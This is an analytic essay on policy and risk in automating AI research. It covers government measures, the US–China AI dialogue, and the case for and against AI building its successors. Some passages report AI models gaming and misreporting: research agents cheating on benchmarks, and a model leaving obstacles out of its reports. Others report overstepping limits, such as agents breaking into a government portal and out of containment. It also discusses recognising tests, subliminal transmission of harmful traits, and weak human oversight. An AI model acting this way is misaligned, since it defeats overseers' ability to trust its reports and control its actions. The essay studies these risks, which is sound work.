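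The conclusion about safety techniques is stronger than the forecast, because AISI tests these techniques itself and would probably know if good evidence for them existed. The forecast depends on whether recent trends continue, and some are only loosely related to AI research. For example, AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was once doubling every eight months, and by February it was doubling in less than five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The strongest models since then have improved even faster. But hacking tasks usually have clearer goals than research does.

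Burnham told a committee of MPs the same day that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He wants nations to "draw a line in the sand" by agreeing that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and he hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four proposed guardrails:

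- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- AI works for the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Almost any government could agree to human control, because the phrase rules out little. Xi used nearly the same words in Shenzhen. A developer whose staff approved every result without reading it could claim to comply. To prevent this, the compact would have to define control, for instance as a minimum amount of review or a list of decisions that only people may make. The guardrails on openness and independent checks are more useful, since they would at least let outsiders find out how much of the work a company still reviews.

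The G20 leaders won't meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, only four months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long, and AISI will publish details of proposed standards before this December's G20 summit in Miami. Any compact would need support from Trump, who opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

At home, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but Downing Street hasn't said how much of it is for testing. The government will also pass a bill requiring essential services, such as energy and water, to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. Burnham thinks AI tools made possible a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry. The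 attack is a good reason to pass the bill but weak evidence about self-improvement, because criminals can do great damage with existing models.

None of these measures requires a developer to open its research to inspection or slow that research down. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. After the Hugging Face break-in, UK Parliament published a letter asking whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a condition would restrain developers, although a developer could withdraw its products from Britain and continue its research elsewhere.

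### The European Union's rules for large models

The European Union has gone furthest towards a binding rule. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. An explanatory passage in the Act lists models "training other models" among the dangers to consider.

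A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. Under the code, developers should consider a model's ability to automate AI research and improve itself when they assess its risks. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. As with the companies' own policies, each developer largely decides what counts as acceptable, but the European Commission can question the decision.

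Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines aren't much of a deterrent, because a developer that gets a few months ahead might increase its revenue by far more than 3%. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which would cost a developer much more.

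However, the Act mainly covers models that reach the market. A developer that kept its best model for internal research could argue that the Act's duties never applied to that model, since the Act exempts research and development before a product goes on sale. Regulators could reply that the Act's explanatory text says models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. A court would have to decide, and by then the developer might have finished building the model's successor.

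### Allowing automation and ordering it

The table sorts the main measures by their effect on AI's work inside a company.

| Measure | What the government uses | Effect on automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Easier permits, fewer rules | Permits it and makes it easier to expand |
| US Genesis Mission | Public money and computers | Pushes automated science, with some benefit to AI research |
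| White House accord | Voluntary promises | Permits it, with an outside auditor |
| US chip controls | Binding rules | Restrain it in China |
| China's AI Plus plan and investment fund | Public money and targets | Push the use of AI in general |
| China's registration rules | Binding rules | Permit it before public release |
| British funding for AISI | Public money for testing | Permits it while improving knowledge of the risks |
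| EU rules for large models | Binding rules | Restrain it, perhaps only for models on the market |

None of these measures requires a company to let AI systems build their own successors. Governments have little need to require it, because companies already have commercial reasons to automate. The lack of a requirement is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a limit, because a state could impose one without abandoning a programme on which its own officials' careers depended. It would still have to overrule its companies, which is difficult but is what regulators do in other industries.

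But governments can come to depend on the developers they permit to do this work. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs "to continue at the frontier". A government that relies on its developers for national defence will find it hard to stop them, even if it never ordered the work. A public contract for AI-run model development, a deadline for achieving it, or government computing power reserved for it would be clearer evidence that a state had begun to push for such development.

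### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a first discussion of AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported by Yicai (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost identical, but the White House called the subject "super intelligence" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing called it AI and expected the exchange "in November".

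The preparations were slow to become public. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked when the first meeting would be, referred the reporter to another department, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN later reported, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Trump and Xi had talked about AI in Shenzhen eight days before that date, but as leaders rather than as specialists in a working exchange.

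After the leaders' meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in major military operations. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying.

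The warning channel could help even rivals. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche asking how either government could assure the other that a break-in by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government data portal. In a similar case between the United States and China, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation.

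The governments can use the channel only if they know about such incidents themselves. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to notify the other side (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Public statements in November still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

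Even a channel that worked well would reveal little about automated AI research, because a company that hands more and more of its research to agents may never have an incident to report. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that he hoped the dialogue would also cover ways to test advanced models before their release. Gilad Abiri similarly proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both ideas would be more relevant to self-improvement if they applied before a developer used a model in its own research, which may be months before release.

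### "If we stop, China will not"

American opponents of a slowdown often say that China would carry on if the United States stopped. This assumes that Chinese developers want to build self-improving AI, that they could do it soon, and that their government would let them continue after an American halt.

The first claim is fairly well supported. Alibaba and MiniMax have said publicly that they want AI to improve itself, and they have the same commercial reasons to pursue this as their American rivals do. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

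The evidence is more mixed on how soon they could succeed. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. But Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in making its own AI chips, and the new American rules make foreign chips harder to rent. A shortage of chips would slow automated research. Chinese progress might also slow if American companies stopped. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If the accusation is true, some Chinese progress depends on copying better American models.

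Bessent's view of the chips therefore weakens his argument against slowing down. If China is years behind in hardware, the United States can pause for some time without losing its lead. OpenAI's two main pauses of 2026 totaled 25 days, about an eighth of the average gap between American and Chinese models. A halt of several years, however, could give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up.

Nobody has tested whether Beijing would stop its companies from automating AI research, because the United States has never offered to halt such research on condition that China does the same. The claim that China will never stop is therefore an untested prediction. Xi's call for human control commits him to nothing, so it is weak evidence that China would stop, and his government's agreement to a dialogue is only slightly stronger evidence.

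Chinese officials have at least as much reason as American officials to believe that the other country wouldn't stop if theirs did. Bessent has said that America "must stay ahead", and Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins". The United States also tightened its chip restrictions three days before the two presidents met. The security dilemma can therefore keep both governments in the race even if each is sincere.

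Companies' claims about competition with China also tend to support policies that would benefit them. In March 2025 OpenAI told the Trump administration that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones could not use copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". It wanted to be free to train on such work. Competition with China has also been used to argue both for restricting chip exports and for allowing them. Anthropic has proposed export controls that would weaken its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued for selling them to China. Trump cited the rivalry to support some sales, saying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves".

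Chinese state media do something similar. In an editorial on 12 November, *China Daily* (2026) accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China, and urged it not to politicise technology. The contradiction is real, but ending the restrictions would also give Chinese developers the chips they lack. None of these arguments is wrong just because it is convenient, but companies and officials who gain from a claim about a rival have little reason to check it. A government could find out much more by making the other side a specific, reciprocal offer.

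## Weighing the case for letting AI help build its successors

Fear of a rival is one reason to let AI help build its successors. Even a developer with no competitors would have other reasons, because automated research might make AI safer or bring its benefits sooner. But an argument for giving researchers an AI assistant may not justify replacing the researchers, so it matters how much automation each argument supports.

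### Agents can do safety research too

If agents speed up the work that makes AI more capable, people doing alignment research without agents will fall behind. But agents can do alignment research too, and a developer can run thousands of them. A developer that automates both kinds of work might therefore be safer than one that automates neither.

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike set up a "superalignment" team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which would then help align far more capable systems. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI dissolved the team before anyone had properly tested the idea behind the plan.

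Leike moved to Anthropic and worked on the first of its two main experiments, in which Claude agents scored 97% and two human researchers scored 23%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment. A small model with half a billion weights labels the training examples for a model eight times its size. The small teacher stands in for people, and the larger student for an AI smarter than they are. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% by training on correct answers, a student that reaches 70% with the teacher's labels has recovered half of the gap and scores 50%.

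The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The two researchers had spent their week tuning four published methods, so the experiment didn't compare the agents with people free to invent new methods. Each of the nine agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and did worse.

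The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could learn the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and seeing whether its score rose.

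The second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents ten faults to fix, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and spent about half an hour training a small open model with it. It then saw its score and tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test data, and another AI system read their code to enforce this.

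Each fault had three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. This stopped an agent from succeeding by fixing only the easiest version of a fault.

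According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 safety researchers who each had up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human ideas closed 20%. However, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so the averages greatly overstate the agents' advantage over a good researcher.

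The comparison also favours the agents in other ways. People submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding chips, and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not much less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, but would work 30 times as many hours. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They don't treat it as a direct comparison between people and agents.

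*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another account of the study, reports that the trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the check on general ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The monitors also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

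A further test came closest to AI aligning its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 was working directly towards a better score on the audit that produced these figures, whereas the main experiment used the same kind of audit as an independent check. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether such gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

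### Whether anyone can check the results

These experiments gave agents problems whose solutions could be scored. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at AISI, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the most important safety work has no such score. A developer can't put a possibly dangerous AI in charge of something vital to see whether it betrays people, so it has to run safer tests and judge what they imply about real use. People may make systematic errors in that judgement. They think this could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with confidence even if none of its research agents had tried to sabotage anything.

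Counting the same evidence several times can make a model seem safer than it is. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Each of three tests would miss this 10% of the time, and a safe model always passes. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all three has about a 0.025% chance of being dangerous. But if all three depend on the model not realising it is being tested, they may fail together. If they always do, the chance is about 2.4%, nearly a hundred times higher. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, so a thousand supporting studies by such agents could provide little more evidence than one.

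Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Training rewards work that looks right to a human judge, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that judges miss. Some will be errors no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. Checking is already unreliable. Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had missed the severe misalignment behind its models' break-ins.

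The argument also fails if capability research speeds up more than safety research does. Suppose the next model takes twelve months to build and its safety work takes nine. If agents make the building four times as fast and the safety work twice as fast, the model is ready after three months and the safety work after four and a half. The safety work then finishes six weeks after the model, instead of three months before it. Chen and colleagues see a smaller speedup in safety research as a real possibility, because the hardest faults may appear only in agentic tasks that run for days, and each experiment would then take days too.

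A developer could respond by giving safety research more agents, or by holding the model back for six weeks. It could also use agents on problems where results can be scored and free its researchers to work on the others, as Wen and colleagues recommend. Both experiments support that use, but they don't show that agents can decide whether a model is safe, because people had already decided how to score the results.

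### Cures and discoveries sooner

More capable AI could speed up medicine and science, and automated research could produce that AI sooner. Slowing that research therefore means accepting that some people may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, made a version of this argument in a 2025 debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball expects that by about 2030 an AI system could have solved long-standing problems in mathematics and made a century of progress in some sciences in five or ten years. The same system would also be speeding up AI research, and he fears that a law against superintelligence would ban such a system.

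Tegmark replied that people can get the cures from AI tools they know how to control. One of his favourite examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It is some of the best evidence that AI can help biology, and human researchers designed it. A developer that wants to cure cancer can also assign its research agents to cancer instead of the next model.

Automated AI research can bring a cure forward only by as much as it brings forward the AI the cure needs. If that AI is four years away and automation doubles the pace, it arrives two years sooner. Clinical trials would still take time. Ball himself complains that American drug regulation is badly suited to personalised treatments because it relies on average results from large groups of patients. If he is right, reforming the trials might help patients more than a smarter model would.

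This reply works less well for cures that need AI far beyond today's, because delaying that AI would delay the cures. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so delaying a complete cure by two years could lead to 20 million deaths, or about 0.25% of everyone alive. But if the extra two years lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points, the delay would on average prevent more deaths than it caused, even without counting future generations.

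The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of the risk. In the debate, Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills people on that scale at around 0.01%. A delay can't remove more risk than there is, so at that figure it wouldn't be justified. He later said he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said no argument could get him below 1%. At 1%, the delay would be justified if it removed a quarter of the risk.

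### Careful developers have to stay in front

A third argument starts from the belief that somebody will automate AI research whatever anyone else does. The leader will have the most influence over how it happens and the most time to spend on safety, so a careful developer should automate fast enough to stay ahead of careless ones.

Some evidence supports the claim about influence. Anthropic published its first policy with capability thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by May 2024. A developer with no products would probably have influenced them less. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with a large enough lead can also complete every safety check.

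But every competitor can make the same argument, and if five developers each automate because they believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to lead. Some of OpenAI's senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over safety concerns, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. They may all have been sincere, but the result was more companies in the race.

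Even a developer that really is more careful than its rivals can raise the risk of disaster by joining the race. Suppose a careless winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a careful one 10%. If the careful developer enters and has a 50% chance of winning, the average risk falls to 15%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and the risks rise to 28% and 14%, the average is 21%, which is higher than the 20% if it had stayed out.

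Commercial motives also make the claim hard to judge from outside. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. A startup founder interviewed for the paper said that holding a model back is expensive because AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year. A company under that pressure would want to stay in front even if it cared nothing about safety. Its claim to be careful would be more convincing if it said in advance how much of its lead it would give up for safety work, and then gave up that much.

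### Gradual automation or a sudden jump

If governments kept agents out of AI research for five years, models and data centres could still improve in the meantime. Once the restriction ended, or somebody broke it, developers could put very capable agents to work on a huge stock of chips all at once. With gradual automation, people would instead learn to supervise agents while the agents were still weak enough that mistakes could be fixed.

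Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected a gradual path, with AI going from a coding aid to a collaborator and then to an autonomous developer. The summer's break-ins also give the argument some support. OpenAI found weaknesses in its containment because it was already using agents, and it repaired them before it had agents that could run its research without people.

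Gradual automation doesn't guarantee a gradual speed-up, however. If AI does its share of the work 50 times as fast as people would, the bottleneck formula gives these results:

| Increase in AI's share of the work | Speed-up before | Speed-up after |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 60% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| From 90% to 100% | 8.5 | 50 |

Each step hands AI another tenth of the work, but the second has a far greater effect. A member of the AI Futures Project made a similar prediction in February 2026, in a comment on Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He thought AI was then speeding up research by less than 50% and expected the pace to rise dramatically at around full automation. Years of practice with modest speed-ups might prepare people poorly for such a rise.

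Gradual automation can also pass errors from one generation of AI to the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of agents helps people judge whether the next is safe enough to join the research. Each judgement is easier if the next generation is only slightly more capable, but smaller steps require more judgements. If each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. Automation also leaves less time for each judgement. Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks that even on a cautious forecast developers might produce noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four.

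This is still a good argument against banning agents from AI research and changing nothing else, but it gives little support for automating the last tenth of the work, where the sudden jump is most likely.

### Ball's case for asking how, not whether

Programmers have long used software to improve software. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, and it can translate its own code too. AI agents that write training code look like a continuation of this practice. If there is no clear point at which a tool becomes a successor's designer, it may make little sense to ask whether to allow AI to build AI.

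The comparison with compilers can also support an argument against an intelligence explosion. According to *Is recursive self-improvement possible?*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang uses it this way because compilers can improve themselves only up to a point. A better compiler can produce a faster version of itself, but using that version to compile the same code again produces the same program. The long, safe history of compilers is also weak evidence that research agents will be safe, because a research agent might decide what to build next, which a compiler never does.

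Ball's own argument is about automating work inside AI companies. In February 2026 he wrote in Hyperdimensional that the debate should be about how this automation will occur rather than whether it will. His prediction that it will occur may well be right, but it is separate from his reasons for opposing a ban. He thinks a legal definition of superintelligence would also cover useful systems, and that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligent system is safe without building at least parts of it. He also thinks that if only one approved group could do that, it would have a dangerous monopoly.

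Tegmark answered that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could require a company to satisfy independent experts that its system won't cause certain harms, as drug companies must. Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation rules instead require specific claims about parts such as turbine blades. He also thinks early rules tend to entrench mistaken assumptions. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his big concern is that we'll "lock ourselves in" to a bad dynamic.

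He doesn't want to leave companies entirely to themselves, though. He points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models, but that neither law provides a way to verify what the companies report. In Hyperdimensional he proposes private verifiers under federal oversight, similar to financial auditors. He admits that the industry could capture them or that their work could become a formality.

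Ball is right that there is no natural boundary between a coding assistant and an autonomous researcher, but laws often set useful limits without one. Speed limits are useful even though driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous just above them. Field and colleagues quote one proposed limit from AI scientists who declared in Beijing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The 25 researchers were split on whether such red lines are a good idea, but almost all of them favoured more transparency. Asking how to automate AI research can also reopen the question of whether to automate it, because one possible answer is that people must keep certain decisions for themselves.

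### How much automation the arguments justify

The case for AI assistance is strong. Coding tools and agents that run experiments help safety researchers as well as everyone else, and banning them is impractical because there is no clear boundary. The prospect of earlier cures strengthens the case, since it is a reason to want better AI even if people keep directing the research.

The best support for letting AI carry out whole projects under supervision comes from Anthropic's two experiments and from the value of learning to manage agents while they are still fairly weak. That support covers projects whose results people can check without relying on the agents' own account. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers aim for this kind of collaboration by training AI specifically to work with people at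 every stage of research, from forming ideas to running experiments. They think this would be both safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself alone.

None of the five arguments yet justifies removing people. The August experiment comes closest, because its agents did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them an expert's idea to start from. But people still chose the faults, the benchmarks and the rules against cheating. The argument that careful developers must lead could be used to justify removing people whenever a rival did so first, but it would also justify copying almost anything else a rival did. A stronger case would need evidence that agents can make the judgements that have no score, such as whether a new model is safe to use, and that people can find out when the agents are wrong.

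## Weighing the case against letting AI help build its successors

The case for automation depends on people being able to tell when agents are wrong. Opponents doubt that people can keep catching errors as the volume of work grows. They also worry about what a company could do with very fast research, even if its agents worked perfectly.

### Eight times the code, the same hours of review

Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines of code a week and its reviewers have 100 hours to read them, which is 36 seconds a line. Agents raise the output eightfold, about the increase that Anthropic reports per engineer, but the reviewers still have 100 hours. They can now spend 4.5 seconds on each line, or read an eighth of the code properly and leave the rest unread.

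If one line in 1,000 has a serious fault and careful reading finds 70% of faults, the old output contained ten faults a week, and three got through. The new output contains 80 a week. Reviewers who carefully read an eighth of it find seven, and 73 get through. The team could have an AI reviewer read everything first, but it would have to catch about 96% of the faults to bring the number that get through back to three a week. Even if agents made half as many faults per line as people do, the AI reviewer would have to catch 92%.

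If AI reviews AI's code, someone therefore still has to check how reliable the reviewer is. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review would have caught roughly a third of them. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so the automated review is a valuable addition to human review. But Claude and the engineers would both have missed the other two-thirds, and the analysis didn't measure how well Claude would do alone.

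This shift happened quickly at the software firm that set out to double its engineers' output. According to He and colleagues, its developers eventually produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

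Frontier developers show signs of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", thought people there had still been reading the code one or one and a half generations of models earlier. These are only two people's remarks, and OpenAI doesn't publish how much code its staff read.

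Bodkin and colleagues measured how people review code changes in public AI projects run by 224 organisations. By June 2026, people were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024. But comments on changes with no trace of AI had also fallen, to 46% of the earlier rate. Some of those changes probably involved undetected AI, and automated reviewers may now make the routine comments people used to make. A person still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, the same share as in 2024. For accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, the share fell below 30%.

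Other studies of public code differ on how much review agents' work gets. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub got no review and that other AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that merging without review is rare in the typical project and that review of agents' work is improving. Both can be true if a minority of projects produce most of the unreviewed pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged them faster.

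Reviewers also don't need to give every line the same attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, among projects that merge some work unread, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with only 25% of their bug fixes. Sorting changes by risk is sensible, but treating tests as low-risk would be a mistake in AI research, because a faulty test can make a bad model look good.

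Checking also takes skill and concentration, and heavy use of AI may weaken both. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learning a new programming library understood it less well and got worse at debugging when they used AI. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 American workers in which managing several agents at once caused severe mental fatigue. More reviewers would ease the load only if they still understood the work.

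However, people can understand a change without reading all of it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors ask the staff responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI's help, and that the company stop any release that depends on the research if they can't. This would be better than counting comments because it would test understanding directly. The existing figures show that human attention per line has fallen a lot, but not how much harm this has done.

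### How a flaw could reach the next model

A fault in a model that helps build its successor can spread to the successor through the training data, the tests or the code, whereas a fault in ordinary software stays there until somebody fixes it.

If a model writes training examples for its successor, the examples will reflect its habits. If it grades answers and scores confident ones slightly higher than correct ones, training will reward the successor for sounding confident. If it writes a practice environment whose grader accepts a faked solution, the successor learns to fake solutions. A person might notice any one of these mistakes, but would struggle to inspect a thousand practice environments as closely as the first few.

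Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated the first route in the laboratory in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They made a model prefer owls, had it write lists of numbers, and then trained a copy of the original, unaltered model on those lists. The copy came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies passed on in a similar way. Filtering the data for suspicious content would not have stopped this. But the effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so it is a greater danger among versions of one model than between a model and a successor trained from scratch.

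There seems to be no public case of a dangerous tendency growing from one frontier model to the next because AI did the research. GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra had, but OpenAI has published no evidence that it learned this from an earlier model. Anthropic says today's rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. This is conjecture, and Anthropic presents it as one of several possible futures.

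Whether a flaw grows or dies out depends on how strongly each model passes it on and how much of it the developer removes. Let $f$ be the share of a model's reports that hide a problem. If training on those reports would multiply that share by $m$, and testing and correction then remove a fraction $d$ of the result, the next model's share is

$$f_{\text{next}} = m(1-d)f.$$

Suppose $f$ starts at 2% and $m$ is 1.5. If the developer removes half of the flaw each time, the share shrinks by a quarter with every generation and is below 0.5% after five. If it removes only a fifth, the share grows by a fifth with every generation and is about 5% after five. A shrinking flaw could start to grow if later models became better at recognising tests, because $d$ would fall.

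These numbers are invented, and real flaws won't follow such a simple rule, but the formula shows what a developer would have to measure. A developer can keep $m$ low by using data and tests that no recent model produced, and can raise $d$ by examining each generation afresh. Bodkin and colleagues point out that removing a flaw from a trained model is expensive because it requires retraining, and that the developer may never detect the flaw. Waiting for a problem to appear is therefore riskier here than in most software.

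### Less time to respond

Suppose a government needs a year to study a new danger and pass a rule, and developers produce a noticeably better model every four months. The rule arrives three models after the one that prompted it. If automation makes AI research five times as fast, the rule arrives fifteen models later. Laws can take much longer than a year. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

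Transformer cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, estimating that full automation could make progress two to 20 times as fast. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks progress could be far faster, with perhaps a thousandfold leap in capabilities in one year. He argues that people most need to go slowly when the worst risks appear, but an intelligence explosion would make that period the shortest.

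Computer security offers a small, early example of the problem. In its first weeks on a defensive project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, according to Anthropic. AI made the search so fast that fixing the flaws became the bottleneck. Defenders had the list first in this case, but attackers with a similar model would need to exploit only some of the flaws before people installed the repairs.

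Faster research also means that a developer loses more progress when it stops. The two main pauses at OpenAI in 2026 lasted 25 days in total. If research were five times faster, the company would lose about four months' worth of progress at today's pace by stopping for the same 25 days. Some repairs would be quicker with AI's help, but staff would still need time to understand what had gone wrong, and meanwhile a rival could pull much further ahead.

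AI could speed up the response to the danger as well as the danger itself. It can draft rules, analyse reports and find vulnerabilities, and a government that used it well might act much faster than governments do now. But a legislature still has to agree, and Anthropic notes that greater intelligence can't bring elections forward or show early what a drug does over decades of use.

Progress inside a company may also take time to have effects outside it. An AI that is excellent at AI research might still need large amounts of real-world data, or long trial and error, before it could run a factory or develop a medicine. Toner and colleagues suggest that this lag could give governments time to act. The lag is a good reason to doubt that everything would change at once, but it is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because the coding skill needed for AI research is close to the skill needed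 to break into computers.

### A huge research staff that outsiders can't see

An automated developer could have far more researchers than any university or government agency. In February 2026, Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional that the effective workforce of each leading American developer would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI agents. Davidson thinks that only dozens of top researchers produce the field's biggest innovations today. A company whose agents matched those researchers could run thousands of copies, limited mainly by its supply of chips.

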